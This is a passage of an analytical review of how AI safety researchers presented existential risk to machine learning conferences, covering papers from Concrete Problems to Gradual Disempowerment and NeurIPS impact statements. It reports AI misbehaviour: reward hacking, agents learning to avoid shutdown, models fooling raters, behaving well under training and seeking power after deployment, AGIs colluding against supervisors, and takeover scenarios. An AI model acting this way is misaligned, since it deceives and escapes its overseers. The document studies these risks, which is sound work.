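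Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly takes a lot of time or effort. The designer of an office-cleaning robot wants an office that would please her after a few hours' careful inspection, but she can't spend a few hours on every practice run. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones without asking about each object. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the full verdict on a small share of runs and letting the robot learn which easily checked signals, such as visible dirt, predict that verdict. A robot trained this way has a reason not to hide dirt under the rug, because hidden dirt would make visible dirt useless as a guide to the full verdict.

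Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without trying anything dangerous. A cleaning robot has to try new ways of mopping to improve, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Programmers can forbid the few dangers they think of in advance. This works for a robot helicopter that must not hit the ground, but much less well for a system that runs a power grid.

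The last problem is distributional shift, where a system encounters conditions unlike those it was trained in. A robot that learned to clean on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash a pet with soap because it has never seen one before.

Office accidents like these are easy to turn into experiments. A student can put a simulated robot among breakable obstacles, rearrange them for every run, and count how many it breaks with and without some new method. She can then compare her results with other people's. Reviewers know how to judge such results, but they would not know how to judge an argument about a superintelligence.

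Researchers with quite different concerns could also use the list. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for difficulties that the original definitions had missed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the wider literature, also cites *Concrete Problems*.

### What three translations keep and lose

The agenda by Russell and colleagues included the older worry about shutdown, which Russell illustrated with his line about fetching the coffee. Amodei and colleagues mentioned this problem only in brackets, in part of one sentence. The same year, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute proposed "safe interruptibility", a machine learning version of the problem.

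In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts it down outside and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. An agent is safely interruptible if it ends up with the behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent updates its estimate of an action's value towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *r* is the reward it just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the last term is the value of the best action available in the next situation *s*′. Because the rule uses the best next action, forcing the agent to take a different one doesn't change this target. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually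 takes next, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough chances to explore, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

The proof addresses an important part of the old worry, that an agent might acquire a reason to avoid the off switch. But it is about what a learner concludes from past interruptions. The older argument is about a planner that has never been switched off and works out in advance that it should avoid being switched off. Correcting the learning rule does not change that agent's plans.

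The rewording kept more of the worry about wrongly specified goals. The 2015 agenda already had a household example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible and so keeps dumping its dirt and collecting it again. It also had a more frightening example, in which very capable systems seize control of their own reward signals. The term "reward hacking" covers both. Amodei and colleagues even noted that if a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive "to coerce or harm them". That is close to the case for extinction risk, but it appears in a list of technical causes, after feedback loops in advertising and before the proposed remedies.

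The rewording leaves out the question of whether anyone would get a second try. In a boat-racing game that researchers often cite, a program ran up a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Its makers could correct the scoring and start again. Amodei and colleagues wrote that designers of today's relatively simple systems can often correct such problems as they go along. The extinction argument is about a system capable enough to stop people from correcting it.

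Distributional shift is the most mathematical of the three and loses the most in the rewording. Russell and colleagues had asked how a system's grasp of human concepts would carry over to "radically new contexts". For Amodei and colleagues, a model is trained on data with one distribution, *p*₀, and then used on data with another, *p*\*. It should often do well on *p*\*, and it should detect when it is doing badly. If only the mix of inputs changes, and the right answer for each input stays the same, a simple remedy is to give each training example *x* the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). Suppose noisy recordings make up 10% of a speech system's training data but 50% of the recordings it will process in use. Each noisy recording then counts five times, and each clean one about 0.56 times. If only one training recording in a thousand were noisy, each noisy one would count 500 times, and a handful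 of them would dominate the result. Weighting could not help if the training data contained no noisy recordings.

People who fear extinction worry about a system that stays competent in a new situation but uses its competence for the wrong end. The situation they have in mind is one in which the system has become able to overpower its makers, and no training set contains an example of that. Research on distributional shift also covers systems that become incompetent in new conditions, such as a speech recogniser in a noisy room or a classifier given images from a new hospital scanner. An incompetent system is unlikely to take over the world. A researcher could therefore spend a career doing excellent work on distributional shift without ever studying the failure that could lead to extinction.

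### Critch and Krueger keep the name

In June 2020 Krueger and Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, published a research agenda called *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wrote in the preface that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and they suggested four reasons. The problem involves so many people, present and future, that it is hard for a single researcher to take on. Computer scientists were not used to writing about the harm their inventions might do. Most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, so authors tend to explain it in terms of those "for the sake of concreteness". And the idea first became popular as science fiction, which deterred some academics.

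Only the last of these is about stigma. Krueger recalled the mockery in 2026, but this list shows that he already thought in 2020 that respectability was part of the explanation, though not all of it. He and Critch described the overlap with smaller problems as "a feature, not a bug", because it could lead to useful collaborations, and they did not accuse anyone of hiding anything.

Amodei and colleagues had set extreme scenarios aside because talk of them lacks precision. Critch and Krueger, by contrast, chose extinction over other global catastrophes partly because it is *more* concrete: everyone knows what it would mean for humanity to die out, and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. The two papers can both be right, since an outcome may be clear while the route to it remains guesswork. But the contrast suggests that concreteness was not a neutral standard that ruled the subject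 out.

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger set out 29 research directions and for each give a scenario that connects it to human survival. Many are ordinary topics, such as transparency, calibrated confidence and learning people's preferences, and Critch and Krueger expected others to pursue many of them for unrelated reasons. They could be frank because they were writing for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety. ARCHES shows that some researchers were willing to discuss existential risk openly in a technical document, but not how a sceptical conference reviewer would have received such language.

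### The same problems with two sets of motives

The next influential list of problems, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), returned to the quieter manner. Its team included Steinhardt and Schulman, who had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. The paper divided the field into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events. Monitoring means detecting misuse, misleading outputs and hidden functions. Alignment means giving systems objectives that reflect human values and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and rash political decisions.

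They defined the field as research to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and said they expected most readers to be technical machine learning researchers. Their examples of disaster include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, and Chernobyl. In an appendix, they scored each problem's importance, with the top mark for progress that directly reduces the risk of "more plausible permanent catastrophes", meaning existential ones.

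Nine months after *Unsolved Problems* first appeared, its lead author, Hendrycks, published a companion paper with Mazeika, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which made the motive explicit. They wrote that "Much research on AI safety is motivated by reducing x-risk" and cited only *Unsolved Problems* for this. In an appendix, they went through many of the same problems and explained how each bears on existential risk. Only Hendrycks worked on both papers.

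| Problem | Reason given by Hendrycks and colleagues | Reason given by Hendrycks and Mazeika |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) | A face-recognition lock lets in an intruder who wears a certain piece of jewellery | An AI behaves well, then turns on people at a time of its choosing |
| Anomaly detection | Operators need early warnings, as in nuclear plants and air traffic control | A "watchdog" could catch rogue AI systems |
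| Honesty | Language models give fluent explanations that they have made up | A model could deceive people about its plans until they can no longer stop it |
| Cybersecurity | Hackers could damage power grids and take over AI systems | Thieves could copy a dangerous AI, and cyberattacks could lead to war between great powers |
| Seeking power | Part of one sentence, as an example of an unintended goal | A problem of its own, because such systems "could permanently disempower humanity" |

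In the first four rows, a researcher could run much the same experiments for either reason. The last row differs because the choice of motive slightly changed which problems were listed. Both lists contain twelve problems, but the openly existential one has a separate heading for power and no longer has one for robustness to rare events, which the earlier paper had illustrated with stop signs that a self-driving car might misread.

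Even Hendrycks and Mazeika reworded extinction risk, borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineers, who work on chemical plants and aircraft. They described risk as a product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were a steady 1% a year, humanity would last about 100 years on average. One more nine would cut the yearly chance to 0.1% and raise the average to about 1,000 years. Put this way, the argument for caring about extinction looks like an argument for better maintenance. They also hedged, writing that "some" people speculate about existential risk and that many consider it improbable. They wrote that an important problem might attract too few researchers for several reasons, including that people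 do not think it "respectable or serious".

A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), whose title names its subject.

### Which texts machine learning researchers preferred

Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study of whether machine learning researchers prefer AI safety work that is worded to suit them, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They gave introductory texts and talks about AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, and asked how much the researchers liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

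The participants liked *More Is Different for AI* best. It is a series of blog posts by Steinhardt, who had already signed the 2015 letter and helped to write both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems*. A talk by Gates about the interviews with AI researchers came next, along with an essay by Sam Bowman to his fellow NLP researchers. Pieces by Schulman and Russell were in the middle. An explainer by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a grant-making foundation, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI did worst. Gates and Burns concluded that the participants preferred technical material by machine learning researchers to philosophical material. Some participants disliked the emphasis on existential risk or on fears, and wanted something "realistic" instead of "speculative". Amodei and colleagues had given much the same reason in 2016 for leaving extreme scenarios out of *Concrete Problems*.

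Readers of the results soon objected that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. If so, the participants may have liked the posts because they contained little to dispute. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish the posts and carry on as before, while someone who had watched Gates's talk would at least know that alignment was a field and understand its basic arguments. Several readers thought it would have been better to ask how much each text changed the participants' minds.

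The objection is a good one, but the talk by Gates complicates it. Gates spent nearly all of it on alignment and existential risk, and it still came close to the top. Perhaps that was because Gates reported what other machine learning researchers think and answered the objections they raise. Or the participants may have been polite about a talk by one of the people running the study. The texts also differed in author, length, format and difficulty, and 28 people are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The result could mean that naming extinction puts machine learning researchers off, but it fits about as well with the idea that they like to hear from people in their own field.

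### Who reworded on purpose?

Amodei and colleagues said in their introduction that they chose their framing for precision, and did not mention their reputation. Hendrycks said that existential risk motivated much safety research and pointed to his own paper, but in *X-Risk Analysis* he and Mazeika did not explain why the earlier text had said less about it. That same year, he and Woodside remarked that safety had been a "toxic" word, so concern for reputation is a reasonable guess at his motive. It would not cover his co-authors, who may have had other reasons for working on robustness.

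In other cases, the existential motive comes entirely from readers. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", on which researchers can explain how their work might reduce existential risk. As an example, they filled one in for a well-known paper on adversarial training, a method that makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately distorted pictures. On the sheet, they described it as a way to build objectives that a powerful AI could not exploit. That may be a good use for the method, but it is not evidence of why its inventors developed it. Readers also noticed that existential risk was missing from Steinhardt's posts, and some discussed whether it was wise or honest to introduce the subject in its least controversial form. Their reactions do not show what Steinhardt intended either.

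Another explanation, which doesn't involve stigma, is that researchers studied present systems because they had no others. To run an experiment, they had to find a small problem that resembled the large one, and papers normally open with an example that their experiments can address. Hendrycks and Mazeika made the same point in 2022, when researchers still did not "have access to strong AI".

The lack of strong AI explains the examples of the vases and the boat race very well, but it explains less well what authors left unsaid. Hendrycks and Mazeika had no better systems to test than Hendrycks and colleagues, and they recommended many of the same experiments, yet they said on the first page that existential risk motivated their work. Researchers without strong AI are limited in what they can test, but they can still say why they are testing it. Any surviving early drafts of *Concrete Problems*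 or *Unsolved Problems* might show whether anyone stated this motive and then removed it.

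## What do peer reviewers and conference rules accept?

Researchers may leave extinction out of a conference paper because they fear hostile reviewers, or because they expect the paper to score poorly on the review criteria. NeurIPS reviewers judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. On ICLR's 2024 form, reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, then gave an overall rating. A reviewer with no prejudice against the subject could apply either set of criteria honestly and still reject most papers about AI catastrophe.

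### How a fair reviewer would mark the argument

Suppose Hanna, the invented researcher from earlier, leaves out the hospital scanners and submits a paper on her actual belief that a very capable future system might behave well while its makers are watching and act against them afterwards.

Hanna would lose most of her marks on soundness. For an ordinary paper, the reviewer checks whether the method was compared with good alternatives and run often enough to rule out luck. Hanna can't run experiments, because the system doesn't exist. She can argue from premises, as Joe Carlsmith did, but doubt builds up over a long argument. If the reviewer thinks each of five premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. He could find every step plausible and still fairly write that she has not established her conclusion. Hanna could rightly reply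 that a 33% chance of disaster is terrifying, but the soundness score depends on how well her evidence supports her claims.

Originality is also hard to show. People have worried about machines escaping control since long before machine learning existed, so a reviewer can say the idea isn't new. If Hanna adds a new mechanism to the old worry, her paper is more original, but she has even less evidence for the new part.

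The score a reviewer gives a paper on existential risk for significance depends on how likely the reviewer thinks the risk is. A reviewer who puts it at one in ten would consider hardly any other paper at the conference as important, while one who puts it at one in a million might find the paper interesting but unimportant. Reviewers also ask whether other people will build on the work. A doctoral student can start using a new benchmark right away, but it's much less obvious what she should do with an argument that humanity is in danger.

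Hanna could improve her chances with an experiment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a good one by Langosco and colleagues. An agent in a simple game earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key worked well. The experimenters then gave the agent more keys than boxes. It kept collecting keys skilfully, even though it no longer needed most of them.

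Here the agent stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal. People who fear extinction care about this kind of failure, and research on distributional shift often leaves it out. Ngo and colleagues explain why it matters whether an agent loses competence or pursues the wrong goal. They describe an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions should make the agent less clumsy in unfamiliar situations. But if the scoring model is biased, better predictions can make matters worse, because the agent plans more effectively for the wrong goal.

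ICML accepted the paper by Langosco and colleagues. Reviewers could check everything in it because the game, the agent and the count of keys all existed. But an agent that hoards keys is harmless, and the step from there to a system that overpowers its makers still rests on argument. Hanna could include that step in her discussion section, but it wouldn't raise her soundness score, and a reviewer who disliked it might mark the paper down.

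### What the most cited papers mention

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, examined the field's values through 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers marked, line by line, what each paper presented as good about its work. They also recorded how it justified the project and whether it considered possible harms. Fifteen papers connected the project to a social need, and one discussed a possible negative effect. All 100 papers date from before 2020, when NeurIPS first required broader impact statements.

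The most common value was performance. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), citing the study's 2021 preprint, reports that it appeared in 87% of papers. The article warns that this emphasis reinforces itself, because researchers choose their next projects partly by what earlier papers measured. Abhishek Gupta, in his summary of the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, remarked that people often present machine learning as free of values. That assumption can show in how they write even when they don't explicitly hold it.

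Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, contrasts the field's technical values with those the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Hanna's argument could be consistent, simple and broad in scope, and other people might find it fruitful. Nobody can say yet whether it is accurate, because there is nothing to measure.

The study provides little direct evidence about stigma. Its sample contains no rejected papers, so reviewers may have penalized authors for writing about harm, or authors may never have thought to mention it. Only one paper in the sample discussed a negative effect of any kind, so discrimination and surveillance were about as neglected as extinction.

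Still, a lack of evidence about social effects probably doesn't fully explain the gap between 15 and one, since it should have made authors about as reluctant to promise benefits as to mention harms. Part of the gap is surely advertising, because people who have spent a year on a method want to say what it is good for. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies this sort of analysis to other areas of computer science. It proposes future work to test whether the values in a paper correlate with its citations, funding and authors' seniority, which would come closer to showing what the field rewards.

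### A case for existential risk at ICLR

In August 2022 Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, published a report intended as a concise introduction to the alignment problem for people who know machine learning. He argued that without substantial action to prevent it, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable, with "potentially catastrophic consequences". He hired someone to turn the report into a PDF with academic-style references. Lawrence Chan of Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford later joined him as authors, and ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference. Ngo said that, to his knowledge, no major machine learning conference had previously accepted a paper making a general case that misalignment is an existential risk.

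The argument's premise is that companies will build AGI much as they build chatbots. They train a large network on a lot of data, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the network's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they rate highly more likely.

People who rate an AI system's behavior are easy to fool. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, a program was supposed to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing to the raters. A system that understood its situation, including who was rating it and what they could check, could save such tricks for times when nobody would notice.

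Training might also leave the system with a broad goal, such as acquiring resources, that merely tended to go along with high ratings. Such a system would have reason to behave well during training, because good ratings make people more likely to deploy it and the training process less likely to change its goal. After deployment those reasons weaken, and it might start to seek power openly.

The evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on. The claw is a real case of a program fooling its raters. For self-knowledge, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann report that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. It also judged correctly every time whether a news article could have been in its original training data. That is a first step towards telling training from deployment, but they note that they tested only whether it could detect text that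 could not have been in that data. For power-seeking, they cite a proof by Turner and colleagues that ideal agents with randomly chosen goals tend to move towards high-power situations, where a situation's power is its average value over a wide range of possible goals. The theorem is sound, but trained networks are not ideal agents and their goals are not chosen at random.

The paper only sketches two scenarios for the last step, in which AGIs take control from humanity. In one, AI assistants manipulate their users and take over more and more decisions until they effectively run large corporations. In the other, AGIs design new weapons and use them for extortion or attack. The nearest real example of the first is people falling in love with chatbots, and of the second, a drug-discovery system that researchers repurposed to design chemical weapons.

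The conference text has this last step in an appendix, along with the statement, on the twenty-fifth page, that misaligned AGIs in control of such levers of power would be "an existential threat to humanity". The public preprint, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), has the same title and largely the same argument. A later revision, which cites work from 2024, has both the sketches and the statement in the main text.

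The abstracts also differ. In the preprint, Ngo and colleagues argue that AGIs "could learn to pursue goals that conflict" with human interests, and conclude that deploying them "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world". The ICLR abstract has no sentence about losing control. In it they "examine the technical difficulty of fine-tuning hypothetical AGI systems" and call the work a "position paper", a label the preprint doesn't use until its introduction. Smaller wording changes have a similar effect. The conference text has "large-scale tail risks" instead of "large-scale risks", and "accident risks" where the preprint has AGIs that may pose "risks" big enough to threaten civilization. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had made "accident" the respectable word for such risks in 2016.

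The same three people present the same argument in milder terms to the conference than to the public, but the two texts don't show why. The main text of the ICLR version fills exactly nine pages, the limit that year, while the preprint runs well beyond nine. Some material had to move to the appendix, and authors sensibly move the part with the least evidence. The page limit therefore explains the appendix well, but not the abstract, where a sentence about human control would have taken two lines. ICLR publishes its reviewers' reports, which might show whether a reviewer asked for the abstract to be toned down.

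The quieter version is still open about the danger. Its first page mentions earlier arguments that misaligned AGIs could threaten human civilization, and its main text calls deploying power-seeking AGIs "an unacceptable risk", so a reviewer would have known what the paper was about without reading the appendix.

Writing for machine learning researchers also improved the argument in places. One early reader, trying to think like a sceptic from the field, complained that Ngo had answered an obvious objection, that people could use some AGIs to supervise others, only in a footnote. His reply was that the AGIs might collude. The conference version has several paragraphs on collusion, including a list of conditions that would make it hard to spot. It also adds tests on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not released when Ngo published the first version.

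Ngo, Chan and Mindermann addressed the review criteria openly. In a passage of the "reviewed manuscript" that isn't in the preprint, they wrote that "we mainly contribute conceptual analysis of existing findings" rather than new experiments or theorems, which they said was typical of ICLR position papers. They also defended reasoning about dangers that nobody can yet observe or define exactly. They argued that networks are so opaque that informal analysis is often the best anyone can do, that new abilities can appear with little warning, and that rapid progress leaves less time to wait. A reviewer could accept all three points and still doubt the conclusion, since the need for informal reasoning doesn't make a particular informal argument correct.

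### Tracks for position papers

ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. ICLR had no such track in 2024. Authors in these tracks argue for a view about the field and do not need a new method or experiment. Reviewers judge how well the authors make their case and whether the community should discuss it, and they can recommend a paper they disagree with. ICML also asks authors to address opposing views, and it puts "Position" at the start of accepted papers' titles.

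These rules remove most of Hanna's difficulties. She no longer needs an experiment, and a reviewer who thinks her conclusion has a 33% chance of being true can still say that she argued for it well. Reviewers still judge significance, so one who finds the subject silly can reject her paper. The tracks also take papers on many other subjects, so the organisers of ICML and NeurIPS did not create them specifically for papers on extinction.

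The preprint *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions existential risk in its subtitle. ICML accepted a version for its 2025 position track under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. David Krueger is one of the six authors.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control without any AI plotting to take it. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. A state that depends on taxing its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, it would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

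Competition would drive the change. A firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that let AI systems decide faster. Workers would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, which would speed up their replacement. Problems in one area would also spread to others. Voters might try to protect their jobs through the state, but companies that had grown rich on AI could spend money to change both the law and the voters' minds.

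In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through investments or a basic income but have little say over what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities in a world that looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

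Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with economic statistics and history where a normal ICML paper would have experiments. They note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. These figures are good evidence that the present economy runs largely on people working and buying, but not of what would happen if it stopped doing so. The paper admits this when it says that such dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A sceptic could answer that governments might redistribute the gains, or that citizens who owned the machines would keep their influence, and no existing dataset would settle the matter.

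Ngo, Chan and Mindermann were more cautious in their conference abstract than in their preprint, while Kulveit and colleagues chose a more direct title for the conference. The difference in venue probably explains much of this contrast, because a position track rewards authors for stating a position. The dates may matter too, but two papers are too few to separate the causes. Neither case shows what happened to similar papers that reviewers rejected.

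### Does demanding evidence lead a field to understate danger?

Reviewers have good reasons to insist on evidence. The AI winters gave them cause to distrust confident predictions about thinking machines. Frightening scenarios are also easy to invent, and a conference that accepted them without evidence would soon fill its proceedings with them.

But the same rule can lead anyone who judges the danger by what the field publishes to underestimate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have thought of ten independent ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 10% chance of being real. Reviewers who want solid evidence would reasonably reject a paper on any of them. The chance that at least one of the ten dangers is real is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but someone who searched the proceedings would find no papers about them.

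Accepting all ten papers would also be an error, because on average nine of the ten dangers would be imaginary and readers would learn to ignore them all. The obvious compromise is to publish such arguments with a clear label for how much evidence supports them. A position paper track does roughly this, but it works only if readers don't take the label to mean "not serious".

Climate scientists have argued about this problem for longer, and some of their predictions have since been tested against data. In *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* (2007), James Hansen complained that his colleagues' caution was keeping the public from hearing about a possible large rise in sea level. He granted that caution is part of the scientific method, but suspected that researchers who played down the danger had more success getting funding. He recalled that the US Department of Energy had reversed a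 decision to fund his group after he published a paper on global warming in 1981.

Someone who reads Ngo, Chan and Mindermann but stops before the appendix can miss the most frightening possibility, as could someone who remembered only the range from a 2007 projection of sea level rise. In that projection, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the rise at 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The IPCC said openly that the range left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists did not understand well enough to quantify.

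Hansen instead calculated that if melting ice sheets added one centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005, and that amount doubled every ten years, the total by 2095 would be about five metres. He couldn't prove that the doubling time was right, but he was confident that it gave a better estimate than a linear increase. In 2021 the IPCC gave likely ranges for 2100 from 28 centimetres to about one metre across its emissions scenarios. On present knowledge, the 2007 range was too low, as Hansen had suspected, and his own figure was much too high.

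In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed studies that compared climate predictions with later observations. They concluded that scientists had underestimated at least some important effects of warming, particularly in IPCC reports. They also found overestimates, but less often. They attributed the pattern to a habit of judgement and did not accuse anyone of hiding results. Scientists value restraint, moderation and a dispassionate manner, they argued, and so hold dramatic results to a higher standard than undramatic ones.

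The habit could easily exist in machine learning, where people have called talk of superintelligence "science fiction" for years, but the parallel with climate science is limited. Brysse and colleagues could identify underestimates by comparing predictions with later measurements from tide gauges and satellites. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk in this way, so a field that understated the risk would look the same as one that was correctly sceptical. Climate scientists also agreed on the basic mechanism, that carbon dioxide traps heat, and argued mainly about how much warming to expect and how soon, whereas many machine learning researchers doubt that the mechanism behind AI catastrophe exists.

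The pressures differ as well. IPCC authors must agree on a text that governments will approve line by line, while conference authors need to satisfy only a few reviewers and an area chair. There are also rewards for dramatic claims about AI, since companies may profit when their products sound powerful and newspapers like stories about the end of the world.

Researchers could still run part of the climate test on AI. They can't test claims about extinction this way, but papers like that of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also make several smaller predictions about what models will soon do, such as recognising when someone is testing them or exploiting mistakes in their ratings. Researchers could collect such predictions from conference papers and from less formal writing by the same people, then check which came true and when. If the conference predictions more often proved too mild, that would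 be evidence that peer review, or the expectation of it, had led researchers to understate what was coming.

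## What did authors write when NeurIPS asked about broader impacts?

Machine learning researchers who wanted to mention extinction in a conference paper had no natural place to do it until 2020, when NeurIPS began requiring a broader impact statement. *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (Ofer, 2020) quoted the new rule on LessWrong, a web forum where many people worry about extinction from AI. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects and "future societal consequences" of their work, including both good and bad outcomes. The statement didn't count towards the page limit.

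Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had proposed something similar in 2018. The NeurIPS organisers argued that because the field now affected society so much, researchers should think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products. That wording did not exclude extinction, which would clearly be a consequence of failure.

Ofer's readers disagreed about what would happen. Gordon Seidoh Worley expected some authors to write "extra fluff sections" but hoped the habit would gradually make safety work more acceptable in the field. David Kristoffersson also liked the idea but warned that without guidance "people will think of wildly different things". Another reader called the idea "wokeness gone wild".

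### From a required statement to a checklist

A bad impact statement was not enough by itself to get a good paper rejected. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes the requirement's first year. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and if its technical reviews were strong, the chairs passed it to a group of ethics advisers. Only 13 of more than 9,400 submissions reached the advisers. The chairs rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

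The 2021 chairs dropped the compulsory statement. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors now filled in a checklist covering topics such as limitations, code and data, and one item asked whether they had discussed any potential negative social impacts. They could answer "no" without having the paper rejected for it. They could put the discussion wherever they liked, but it now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Any discussion of social harm therefore left less room for describing the method.

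The chairs also gave examples: disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, fairness, privacy and security. In its ethics guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) asked about personal information in datasets and about bias against people of a particular race, gender or sexuality. All of these concern present harms. Ethics reviewers could comment on a flagged paper, and in extreme cases the chairs could reject it on ethical grounds. The chairs already had that power under the 2020 call, although later accounts sometimes date it to 2021.

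The rules have changed little since then. In 2025 and 2026 NeurIPS still required the checklist but no separate section on broader impacts, though it told authors to consider negative impacts. The eight areas of particular concern in the 2026 handbook are safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. Under safety, NeurIPS tells authors to consider foreseeable situations in which someone could use their technology to "harm, injure or kill people", including through side effects. Read literally, this includes human extinction, but an author who regards extinction as speculation won't count it as foreseeable. The handbook doesn't mention humanity losing control of AI. ICML also had an impact statement in 2025, and told authors who used copyrighted training material to discuss that in the statement. Its ethics categories that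 year included privacy, security and compliance with the law.

### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest read "Not applicable".

About 10% of authors effectively opted out, which the rules allowed if their work was very theoretical or had no particular application. Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous and treated 45 of them as opt-outs, so the true share could be a few points lower. The share varied by much more than that between subjects, from 25% in theory and 24% in optimization to 2% in applications and 1% in the social aspects of machine learning.

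Ashurst and colleagues counted words to see what the statements were about. Apart from general terms such as "societal" and "human", the most common words about social effects concerned privacy, bias and fairness, robustness, and safety. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, "robustness" 260 times and "safety" 202 times.

"Robustness" and "safety" are also the words that researchers worried about existential risk had adopted when presenting their work to machine learning audiences. A count can't show whether an author who wrote "safety" was thinking of a delivery robot or the end of humanity.

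Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, closely read a smaller sample of 300 statements from the same year and grouped their contents into themes. Bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and interpretability in 10% each, and labour in 6%.

Ashurst and colleagues also looked at how specifically authors described consequences and how they expressed uncertainty. They found that some authors considered only immediate effects, in one case those within roughly the next six months. That horizon excludes most of the argument about existential risk. Much of the disagreement there, as with Andrew Ng's remark about Mars, is about timing, including whether a harm thirty years away is worth preparing for now.

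Stanford HCI's *AI Broader Impact Statements*, a web page that demonstrates a text-analysis tool, reproduces ten statements from 2020. The statements use words like "may" and "potentially" to express uncertainty, and none gives a probability for any harm. That's understandable, since nobody knows how likely criminals are to misuse a particular image editor. But the case for worrying about extinction usually rests on a modest probability of an enormous loss, and it is hard to make that case in a format where every harm is described only as possible.

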